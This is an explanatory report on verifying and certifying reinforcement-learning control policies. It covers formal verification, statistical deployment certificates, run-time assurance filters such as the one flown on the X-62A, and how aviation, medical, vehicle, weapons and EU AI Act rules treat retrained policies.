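The robot drives forward only if a + b − 0.15 is positive. Units a and b can each reach 0.1, but a is positive only when the reading is above 1 metre, and b only when it is below. If the verifier bounds a and b separately, it gets a maximum total of 0.05 and can't rule out driving forward. If it splits the range at 1 metre and checks each half, one unit is always zero and the total never exceeds −0.05, which proves that the robot never drives forward.

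Real networks need many more splits. Each unit of this kind is either off or on, so 20 units whose state the verifier can't determine have about a million possible combinations, and 100 have about 10³⁰. Splitting the sensor ranges instead has the same problem. AMLAS-RL's delivery vehicle has 48 range readings, and halving the range of each once produces about 281 trillion cases. Good verifiers rule out most combinations without checking each one, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

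Finding every unsafe input is even harder than finding out whether one exists. In results that Marzari and colleagues collected for a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 1 hour 46 minutes to map all the unsafe inputs. A sampling method mapped about 90 per cent of them in 0.3 seconds, with a small error. The sampling method can't prove that the policy is safe, but developers can use its map to see where the policy needs more training.

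### Following a whole trajectory

A robot that never drives forward into an obstacle can still turn left into a wall. To prove that it won't collide with anything, the verifier has to follow the robot and its surroundings through a whole sequence of decisions:

$$R_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, F(s, \pi(s)) : s \in R_t \,\}$$

R_t is a set containing every state the robot could be in after t steps, and F is a model of how the world responds to each action. If none of the sets up to R_t includes a collision, the robot is safe for t steps, provided F is accurate.

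The sets are usually somewhat too large because the verifier has to simplify their shapes, and the excess carries over to the next step. If each step made the set 5 per cent too wide, the set would be about 130 times too wide after 100 steps and would probably include collisions that could never happen. The verifier can reduce the excess by splitting the set into smaller pieces, but then it has to follow each piece separately.

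Marzari and colleagues do not identify the largest policy verified so far, and they note that reinforcement learning has no standard benchmarks for checking whole trajectories. Recent studies of neural controllers give an idea of the scale. *Closing the Loop* (2026) evaluates verification tools on nine control problems, with networks that include a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units and another with hidden layers of 100, 100 and 20. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) covers networks with up to 1,000 units in a single layer, for a simplified car. With four inputs and four outputs, the largest would have about 9,000 adjustable numbers, whereas networks that process camera images often have millions.

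Developers trained the 1,000-unit network to imitate a conventional controller, so it isn't strictly a reinforcement-learning policy. The physical models in these studies are also simple. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) represents an aircraft by its orientation and rotation rates but not its position, so a proof about that model could not show that the aircraft avoids the ground.

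Verifiers can handle larger networks when they check only one decision, and their annual competition includes image classifiers. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a requirement that used the same network more than once, and a trajectory uses the network at every step.

A policy that remembers earlier observations is even harder to verify, because it may react differently to the same reading on different occasions. A proof has to cover every memory it could have. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how often such policies break a rule instead of proving that they never do. The estimate takes milliseconds, while the computation needed for exact methods rises rapidly with the size of the environment and the memory.

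### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the requirement and the model that the developers wrote down. If they assumed that the sensor could be wrong by up to 10 centimetres and mud makes it wrong by 50, the proof no longer applies. The requirement in the robot example also does not include reaching a destination, so a policy that always turned left would satisfy it.

Developers can also write the requirement incorrectly. Marzari and colleagues define Y as the set of unsafe outputs, but in their robot example Y contains the outputs that rank a turn above driving forward, which are the safe ones. A verifier that applied both definitions as written would report a violation whenever the robot turned away from the obstacle. That mistake would be obvious, but a similar one in a list of several hundred requirements might not be.

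The model of the environment is often the weakest part of a guarantee. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful models of the learning environment among the unsolved problems in verifying reinforcement learning. For example, Le and colleagues check a map of a policy's behaviour built from recorded episodes, which can lack routes that none of those episodes followed. The map can also contain routes that the policy never takes, because it groups similar states. A violation on the map therefore doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe, although Le and colleagues treat it as proof. Testers should replay the violation in the full simulator before they retrain the policy to fix it.

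Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can affect the result. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one tool could correctly prove a requirement while another received credit for disproving it. The organisers now require a counterexample's input to stay exactly within the limits, but a result extremely close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

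Verifiers can have bugs too. A wrong answer in the competition loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10, but the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they rely on one tool producing a valid counterexample to another's proof. If every tool wrongly reported a proof, the error might go unnoticed.

Proofs nevertheless have an advantage over tests in a retraining cycle. An old proof doesn't apply to the retrained network, but developers can rerun the verifier automatically. A sound verifier never passes a network that violates a requirement, so trying 20 versions doesn't weaken the result. With tests, each extra version is another chance for an unsafe network to pass by luck. The version that passes verification may still have got worse at something no requirement covers.

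### Deploy, do not deploy or abstain

When a policy is too large to verify, developers can seek a statistical certificate instead. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for industrial plants. The researchers tested it on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 52 measurements and 12 controls.

The operator first writes a "deployment contract", which describes the conditions the policy will face and how often each will occur. In the experiments, 70 per cent of the conditions were normal and 30 per cent were stressful, with problems such as noisy sensors or delayed controls. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of the contract's scenarios.

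The method then works as follows:

1. A search program runs the policy in about 150 simulated scenarios. It concentrates on those near the border between success and failure, especially ones that are common under the contract.
2. A neural network, the certifier, uses the results to give the policy a risk score between 0 and 1.
3. The developers have already scored 500 other policies and tested each in fresh scenarios to find out whether it was safe. They calculate how far each score fell short, taking 1 as the right score for an unsafe policy and 0 for a safe one. They then choose a margin at least as large as the shortfall for 90 per cent of these policies.
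4. If the new policy's score plus the margin is no more than 0.05, the answer is to deploy it. If the score alone is above 0.05, the answer is not to. Otherwise the method abstains, and a conventional controller runs the plant.

With a margin of 0.02, for example, a policy scoring 0.01 would be approved, one scoring 0.04 would lead to an abstention, and one scoring 0.08 would be rejected.

In the simulations, 4.4 per cent of the policies the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best rival method. The method gave a definite answer for 88.6 per cent of policies and abstained on the rest.

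These error rates are far too high for most life-critical uses. Even a correctly approved policy may fail in one scenario in 20. An episode at the paper mill lasts eight hours, so if the contract matched real conditions, a mill running around the clock could have a failure every week. A much stricter limit would require far more testing. To check with 95 per cent confidence that each of the 500 calibration policies failed less than once in a million episodes, developers would need 1.5 billion failure-free episodes. Jang and colleagues say the method should not replace certification in aviation or medicine.

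Jang and colleagues define failure using a weighted score that combines the rate at which the process breaks its limits, the severity of the worst cases and the recovery time. If the severity and recovery terms were zero, a violation rate of up to 40 per cent would not count as a failure. Frequent violations would probably raise those terms too, but an operator would still have to choose the weights as carefully as a reward function.

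The results also depend heavily on how closely the contract matches real conditions. When the two differed by 30 per cent, the share of approved policies that were unsafe rose from 4.4 to 19.4 per cent. Repeatedly recalibrating the method on recent data reduced this share to 9.2 per cent.

### Retraining until a policy passes

Jang and colleagues prove that the chance of a policy being both approved and unsafe is at most 10 per cent. More than 10 per cent of approved policies could still be unsafe. Also, if fewer than 10 per cent of all policies were unsafe, even a rule that approved every policy would meet the guarantee.

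The proof assumes that the new policy and the calibration policies are exchangeable, which means that the developers obtained the new policy in the same way as the others. Jang and colleagues trained their calibration policies with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds, and used all of them without selection. They acknowledge that selecting policies breaks the assumption. Retraining until a policy passes is a form of selection, so it breaks the assumption too.

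Suppose a training process would produce these results for every 1,000 policies:

| | Ordinary task | Very difficult task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe and approved | 400 | 10 |
| Unsafe and approved | 100 | 100 |
| Not approved | 500 | 890 |
| Chance of releasing an unsafe policy after one attempt | 10% | 10% |
| Chance if developers retrain until one is approved | 20% | 91% |

Both processes meet the guarantee. But developers who keep retraining will eventually get an approval, so their risk depends only on the proportion of approved policies that are unsafe, and nearly all approved policies are unsafe on the very difficult task.

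The table assumes that each new policy is a fresh random draw. Developers who adjust the training after each rejection may do better or worse than the table shows, but the 10 per cent limit does not apply in either case.

In principle, developers could restore the guarantee by calibrating the method on policies that had been retrained and selected in the same way. Jang and colleagues call for at least 50 calibration policies, so this would take at least 50 complete development projects.

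### How run-time assurance works

A run-time assurance system protects against the policy's mistakes during operation. A monitor tracks the state of the vehicle or plant and, where possible, the action the policy is about to take. If that action is unacceptable under a switching rule, a backup controller takes over or changes the action.

The switching rule has to intervene while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a driverless shuttle approaches a stopped lorry at speed v. If the brakes take τ seconds to respond and then slow the shuttle at a rate a, the backup has to act while the distance d satisfies

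$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A shuttle travelling at 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, needs 12 metres to stop. A monitor that intervened 8 metres from an obstacle would be too late to prevent a collision.

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analyse a proposed flight test in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning would fly an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. They give the example of an aircraft that is at the minimum permitted distance from its leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision.

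Run-time protection can intervene in several ways. A switching system carries out a planned manoeuvre and then returns control to the policy, while a latched system keeps control until certain conditions are met. A filter makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft safe. Hobbs and colleagues chose a filter for their proposed test.

Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a measure h of the remaining safety margin. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

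$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h$$

where k is a constant that the engineers choose. If k is 0.5 per second and an aircraft has 100 metres to spare, the margin may shrink by up to 50 metres per second. With 10 metres to spare, it may shrink by only 5 metres per second, and with none, it may not shrink at all. The filter then chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy requested.

If engineers have defined the margin properly, the aircraft always has a permitted action available and never crosses the limit. This guarantee covers whole trajectories without requiring the verifier to analyse the policy, and it would hold even if the policy chose its actions at random.

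### The filter flown on the X-62A

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a related system, Guardrails, flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It enforced limits on altitude, position and g-force while a human pilot, rather than a learned policy, flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break those limits.

Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre immediately. The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees. The smallest safety margin predicted during this manoeuvre, h, determines how much control the pilot keeps:

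$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here u is the command sent to the aircraft, and β sets how early the system intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. As the margin shrinks, the backup's share grows, and if the margin reaches zero, the backup has full control.

In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and the pilot always kept some control. In other tests, he flew towards the edge of the permitted airspace and tried to bank across it, sometimes while also descending towards the floor. Guardrails turned the aircraft to fly along the boundary and returned control to him when he steered away.

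Singletary and colleagues report that the system completed all 14 test points over five flights. Taken alone, 14 successes could come from a system that fails nearly one time in five. The mathematical argument strengthens the evidence considerably, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a harder test than one flying normally.

The flights also showed where the mathematical argument was incomplete. The g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control passed between the pilot and the backup.

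In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the engineers had left changes in airspeed out of its model. An aircraft could therefore satisfy every limit in the system and still become unsafe because of a quantity the engineers had left out. They now suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops safety technology of this kind, so an independent test would be useful.

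### Moving the burden of proof

Run-time assurance reduces what developers have to show about the policy, but they then have to show that the protection works. If q is how often the policy gets into a situation that requires a rescue, m is the chance that the rescue fails, and w is the rate of accidents caused by unnecessary interventions, then

$$P_{\text{accident}} \le q\,m + w$$

Suppose a policy needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours, the protection fails in one rescue out of 10,000, and unnecessary interventions are harmless. An accident would then happen about once in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, testing the complete system against that limit would take 30 million failure-free hours. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 hours without a rescue and 30,000 successful staged rescues. (The combined confidence would be about 90 per cent instead of 95.)

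This is particularly useful when developers retrain often. If the monitor and backup stay the same, most of the evidence about them remains valid, and each new policy has to meet a much looser limit. Developers can also use each intervention as an example of a mistake to correct in the next retraining.

The calculation can be wrong if the staged rescues differ from the real ones, as they may after retraining. A fault shared by the policy and the monitor is even more serious. Suppose both use the same satellite navigation signal, and once in 10,000 hours it is so wrong that the policy steers toward the ground and the monitor detects no problem. Accidents will be about 1,000 times more frequent than the calculation predicts.

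An inaccurate model can cause the same kind of failure. If the shuttle's brakes slow it at only 3 metres per second squared on a wet road, and the backup starts braking 12 metres from the lorry, the shuttle will still hit the lorry at about 6 metres per second.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a shield for simulated driving that depends on an estimate of risk. The shield gives each episode a risk budget and divides what is left equally among the remaining steps. If the budget is 10 points for 100 steps, for example, each action may use 0.1 points at first. If the car has used 8 points after 50 steps, each action may use only 0.04. The limit is stricter in dense or changing traffic. When an action exceeds the limit, the shield replaces it with a safer one.

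Across four driving tasks, the shield reduced collisions from 8.2 to 0.69 per cent of episodes. Tomashevskiy proves that every action stays within the risk limit, but the proof assumes that a safe enough alternative always exists and that the risk estimate is accurate. The estimate is based on distance to other vehicles, so an action can satisfy the limit and still lead to a crash. When cars were merging in the most changeable traffic, collisions fell only from 2.5 to 2.0 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs.

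Some monitors are learned. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) trains one to predict safety violations from the policy's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. On three standard test problems, the monitor predicted violations accurately about halfway through the episode, which would leave time to respond.

Such a monitor needs its own validation, with enough rare failures to measure how many it misses. It may also miss failures caused by the policy's own errors, because if the policy overestimates the reward of a dangerous action, the monitor receives the same estimate. Retraining changes those estimates, so developers may have to retrain and retest the monitor each time, which would remove much of its advantage.

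### When is there a safe fallback?

Run-time assurance works best when engineers know a simple action that is safe in almost any situation. An aircraft at 20,000 feet in empty airspace can turn around. The small aircraft in Aziz and Wei's simulation can hover, although stopping suddenly may put them in the way of aircraft behind them.

The same manoeuvre can be useless or dangerous in other situations. An aircraft about to land may not have room to turn, and two aircraft that start backup turns at the same time could turn into each other. Guardrails did not deal with other aircraft in its tests, though Singletary and colleagues suggest adding this capability.

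Industrial plants often have a conventional controller that can take over immediately, but operators still need to know how safe it is. In Jang and colleagues' simulations, 11.2 per cent of deployments of one such controller were unsafe, compared with 4.4 per cent for the learned policies their method approved. Their fallback is a more cautious version of this controller, but the paper doesn't report its safety separately. When the method abstains from approving a policy, it may replace a policy of uncertain safety with a controller that is no safer.

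Medicine has the fewest simple fallbacks. An insulin pump can stop delivering when blood glucose falls, but it can't remove insulin it has already delivered, and going without insulin for too long is also dangerous. In septic shock, withholding treatment may be fatal, and doctors disagree about the right dose. A hospital can set a maximum dose and have a doctor approve anything unusual. This protects patients from a large overdose but does not help when the policy recommends too little.

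## What does the law already require before deployment and after retraining?

Regulators and military authorities decide which of these tests, proofs and fallbacks developers must provide. As of October 2026, the main laws in the United States, the European Union and Britain mostly treat a learned policy like any other software or equipment, and contain little specific to reinforcement learning.

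| Field | Who approves the system | Main evidence | Position of reinforcement learning | Effect of retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil aviation | EASA, the FAA or another aviation authority | The system does its job without unacceptable hazard | No agreed method of showing this | The new version is a change to an approved design |
| Medical devices, US | The FDA | Safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to a device on sale | Not excluded | New submission if safety could change significantly, unless an authorised plan covers it |
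| Road vehicles, US | No federal body before sale | The manufacturer's own certification | Not excluded | No federal approval, but a recall if the vehicle is defective |
| Road vehicles, UN rules | A national approval authority | Documents, audits and tests | Not excluded | The manufacturer checks whether the approval needs extending |
| Weapons, US | The military and senior defence officials | Verification and realistic trials | Not excluded | Further testing |

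### Civil aviation

An aviation authority has to approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires designers to show that each system performs its intended function and creates no unacceptable hazard. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* applies the same requirements to AI. But conventional methods of meeting them assume that a designer can explain every part of the design, which nobody can do for a large trained network. The FAA acknowledges that the industry has no method of assuring AI's safety.

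The FAA's roadmap is a plan, not a regulation. It classifies AI by whether it changes in service, not by how engineers trained it. "Learned" AI stays fixed after release, so developers can assure its safety during design and validation, according to extracts in Urban Air Mobility News. "Learning" AI keeps adapting, which the FAA warns may weaken its original safety, according to *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. A frozen reinforcement-learning policy would count as learned AI. The FAA wants experience with experimental aircraft and small drones before it allows AI into more critical roles.

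In Europe, EASA has written more detailed guidance but left reinforcement learning until late. Engineers give aircraft software an assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. In the 2024 issue of its AI guidance, EASA says it will initially accept networks trained by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only at level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is D.

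The draft issue that adds reinforcement learning came out on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). Like the 2024 issue, it is a concept paper meant to prepare for formal rules. EASA's first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025. They cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, in AI that assists people or works under their oversight. EASA has said it will extend them to reinforcement learning in future (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*).

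The proposal may also exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that learn online. *Christmas Challenge*, a 120magl blog post about the proposal, lists both as out of scope. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

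The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are also drafting a joint standard, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, that manufacturers could use to show compliance. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA, describes a first issue limited to supervised learning that ends before release. Developers cannot use this issue for aircraft functions above level C. A second issue would add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

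The committee hoped to publish the first issue in June 2026, but one ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments. The target is now 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due on 30 June 2027, so a standard that fully covers it is probably years away.

The limit on assurance levels may delay life-critical policies even longer. A policy that could fly an airliner into a mountain would need level A. Even after the committee adds reinforcement learning to the standard, developers could not use the standard for such a policy unless the committee also raised the limit.

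Run-time assurance might offer a way round this. Engineers can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level if an independent backup would contain its failure. But EASA's 2024 guidance does not allow this for items inside the AI component, which includes the network and the software that prepares its inputs and outputs. A monitor would therefore probably help only if it were outside that component.

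None of these exclusions bans reinforcement learning from aircraft. EASA can agree on requirements for a single project through a document called a Certification Review Item. An applicant with a learned policy could try this route, but would have to work out with the agency much of what evidence is needed.

Retraining an approved policy changes the approved design. Under American and European rules, a change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on matters such as reliability, operation and airworthiness. A major change needs its own approval. A new flight policy would be hard to classify as minor, because retraining can greatly alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. On that view, a retrained network must qualify again,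 though developers may be able to reuse some of the old evidence.

### Medical devices

The FDA has the most developed rules on retraining. A manufacturer generally needs the agency's permission to sell a device that could seriously harm patients. The manufacturer can show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market (510(k) clearance), ask the FDA to create a new category for a low- or moderate-risk device (De Novo), or obtain the much stricter premarket approval for high-risk devices. None of these routes excludes reinforcement learning.

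Some software that only advises doctors is not legally a device, so the rules don't apply to it. One condition for this exclusion is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A neural-network dosing policy would have trouble meeting that condition, particularly when the doctor has only minutes to decide.

After authorisation, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a dosing policy could easily have such an effect. In 2022, Congress created an exception called the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* confirms that these plans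 are available for all three routes to market.

Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises what the FDA recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact.

Suppose a company sells a policy that recommends insulin doses for adults in hospital. Its plan might allow it to retrain the network twice a year on new records, keeping the inputs, maximum dose and type of patient the same. The plan would have to describe how the company will collect the records, retrain the network and test it, and what result the new version must achieve. The company can release any version that meets that standard, but it can't rely on the plan if it wants to treat children as well or change the reward function in a way the plan doesn't describe.

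Under the plan, the FDA therefore reviews the process that produces new versions instead of reviewing each one. The planned test is very important because every retraining is another chance for an inadequate version to pass by luck. The FDA could address this when it reviews the plan by requiring a stricter test for each version.

The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which National Law Review dates to 18 August. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another way to satisfy the law.

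An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart by telling them how to move the probe. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the manufacturer's plan allowed for later modifications. The software does not choose a treatment. A plan for a reinforcement-learning policy that sets drug doses would raise harder questions, because a bad update could harm a patient before anyone noticed.

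### Road vehicles

American car makers themselves certify that each vehicle meets federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before sale, and its standards do not include a driving test for automated software. A company can therefore put a retrained driving policy on the road without showing NHTSA any test results, as long as the vehicle still meets the standards.

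Federal control comes mainly after deployment. Companies must report certain crashes, and these reports supply some of the data in Waymo's comparisons. NHTSA can also investigate a defect and order a recall. In December 2025, for example, Waymo announced a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. It corrected the problem with new software, without bringing the cars in for repair. States can add their own requirements, such as the permits California requires for driverless cars.

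Most of Europe and many other countries use type approval under a 1958 UN agreement. A national authority checks a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and other countries in the agreement accept the approval. One UN regulation covers cars that can keep themselves in lane, and another, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing updates and to assess whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority.

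A retrained braking or steering policy would be an obvious candidate for such a check. But the manufacturer assesses the update first, so if its tests miss a regression, the authority could miss it too.

In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, so this one could not have been in force by October even if the forum adopted it in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to present a safety case, let auditors examine its safety management, put the vehicle through track and road tests, and monitor it in service. These requirements would apply regardless of how the manufacturer trained the software.

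Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a further stage, in which the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving and a named company becomes responsible for how it drives. The principles for judging safety must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a vehicle no longer meets the requirements, for example after a bad update. It plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Much of the detail, including how companies will deal with software changes, depends on regulations made under the Act.

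The United States and Britain would treat the same faulty update differently. If retraining made a car slower to give way to cyclists but left its brakes and lights unaffected, the update would still meet existing US federal standards, and NHTSA might learn of the problem only through crashes or complaints. In Britain, the company's continuing responsibility for the car's driving would cover the change from the day of release, although someone would still have to detect the problem there too.

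### Weapons

The American military tests and approves its own weapons, and civil regulators have no authority over them. The January 2023 revision of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets an operator has chosen. It includes weapons that use machine learning, with no exception for reinforcement learning.

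The directive requires developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who responds realistically. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt from this review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it if there is an urgent military need.

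The rule on changes to weapons is broader than those for cars or medical devices. Once a weapon has completed its initial operational testing, any further change must be verified and tested to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse. Testers must run regression tests, using automated tools where feasible, to identify any new operating states and any change in how the weapon moves between states. New or revised states then need more testing.

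Listing a system's states and transitions works well for software with distinct modes. A weapon might have one state for searching, another for tracking and a third for attacking, and engineers could list the conditions for moving between them. But retraining can change what a policy does within a state without adding a new one. The policy might start to track a civilian vehicle that the old version ignored, while the list of states stayed the same. To satisfy the general duty to check safety features, testers would also have to compare the two versions' behaviour.

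A variant of an approved weapon needs another review by senior officials only if the algorithms, mission, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially. The directive has no numerical test for a substantial difference, so officials have to judge whether retraining has caused one. The directive is department policy, so the Secretary of Defense can change it without an Act of Congress.

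The directive would not necessarily apply to every reinforcement-learning policy on a military aircraft. A policy that flies the aircraft while a pilot selects targets and decides when to fire does not by itself make the aircraft an autonomous weapon. The military's separate rules on airworthiness and flight testing address the risk that such a policy could crash the aircraft.

### The EU AI Act

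The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers many industries at once, and its strictest safety duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices that an outside body must assess.

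Developers will have to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. Before release, they must test the system against measures and probability thresholds that they set in advance to suit its purpose. The system must be accurate and robust enough for that purpose, and its instructions must state its accuracy. If it continues to learn in service, developers must limit the risk that its biased outputs will distort later learning.

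For a policy in the electricity or water supply, the developer can carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The Act does not exclude reinforcement learning, but some of its duties are awkward to apply to it. For instance, developers must use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, but a policy trained in a simulator generates its data during training. A training plan then has to serve much of the purpose of a dataset, as AMLAS-RL recognises.

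A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Suppose a water company uses a policy to control pumps, and the developer planned in the original assessment to retrain it every year on new demand figures. A new version that stays within that plan is not a substantial modification. If the developer discovers an unexpected fault and rewrites the reward function, the developer has to decide whether the change affects compliance. If the developer starts using the policy to control chlorine as well, that changes the intended purpose, and the policy needs a new assessment.

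The Act expressly exempts planned changes to systems that "continue to learn" after release from being treated as substantial modifications. A frozen policy that engineers retrain elsewhere may not fit that description, but planned changes to it should also be exempt, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes. In both cases the developer must document the changes and how it will keep the system compliant. This documentation resembles the FDA's plan, although for some systems nobody outside the company would have reviewed it.

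Retraining can also bring an older system under the Act. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The Act does not specify how much retraining counts as a significant change. An operator might therefore have a reason not to retrain an old policy, even when a new version would be safer.

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU must take those duties into account when it writes new rules for those industries. Article 108 sets this requirement for aviation, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 partly in response. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a combat agent on a Gripen.

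### Duties missing from the rules

The laws and guidance above set no general, binding limit on how often a learned policy may fail. Aviation authorities do have a one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures, but they don't require developers to measure that rate for software, and instead accept evidence that the development process was strict enough for the software's assurance level. IEC 61508, a widely used standard for industrial safety systems, also sets bands of permitted failure rates but relies heavily on good development practice for software.

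The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles come closest to setting a limit for a complete driving system. They give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer can use another measure if it justifies the choice. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to support the indicative figure with 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would take almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours. If the manufacturer released a new version every month, no version would come close to that total.

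In the other cases, the standard is relative or left to judgement. The British government will compare automated vehicles with careful human drivers, and the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks. Under the AI Act, the developer chooses the probability thresholds, so two companies with similar policies could set different ones.

None of these rules expressly requires developers to publish the versions that failed before one passed, or to tell the regulator how many there were. Without that number, a regulator can't correct the final result for repeated testing. The FDA's guidance does recommend that manufacturers record a failed evaluation and hold back the update. The AI Act requires test logs and signed test reports in a system's technical file, which authorities can ask to see, but it doesn't expressly require them for abandoned training runs. In Britain, a company responsible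 for a self-driving vehicle can commit an offence by withholding safety information that it has a duty to provide, and that information could include some failed tests.

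## Should such due diligence be mandatory?

A developer can train and reject twenty versions of a policy, then show the regulator only the one that passed. Whether the law should forbid this, or require more evidence in general, depends on the specific duty, because "mandatory safety testing" can mean at least five things. It is reasonable to support some and oppose others.

### Five different duties

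In the United States, much of this debate has been between two federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can only recommend changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can enforce changes.

Mandatory disclosure is the least demanding requirement for developers, who must submit their safety evidence but don't need anyone to approve it. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated driving on public roads. NHTSA (2020) refused, calling voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety.

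Independent review means someone outside the company judges the evidence. The NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate the self-assessments, and asked Arizona to have experts examine each application before granting a permit. NHTSA replied that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information.

The law can also require a process, such as a documented routine for finding risks and checking that the protections work. The NTSB wanted Arizona to make each applicant submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. When the NTSB reported, Arizona still had no such requirement for cars with an operator inside.

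Requiring a certain level of evidence means setting a pass mark. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a common version, in which an automated car must be at least as safe as a human-driven one. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) opposes demanding perfection, because developers may be unable to reach or afford it. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that a net reduction in harm should be only the starting point for discussion.

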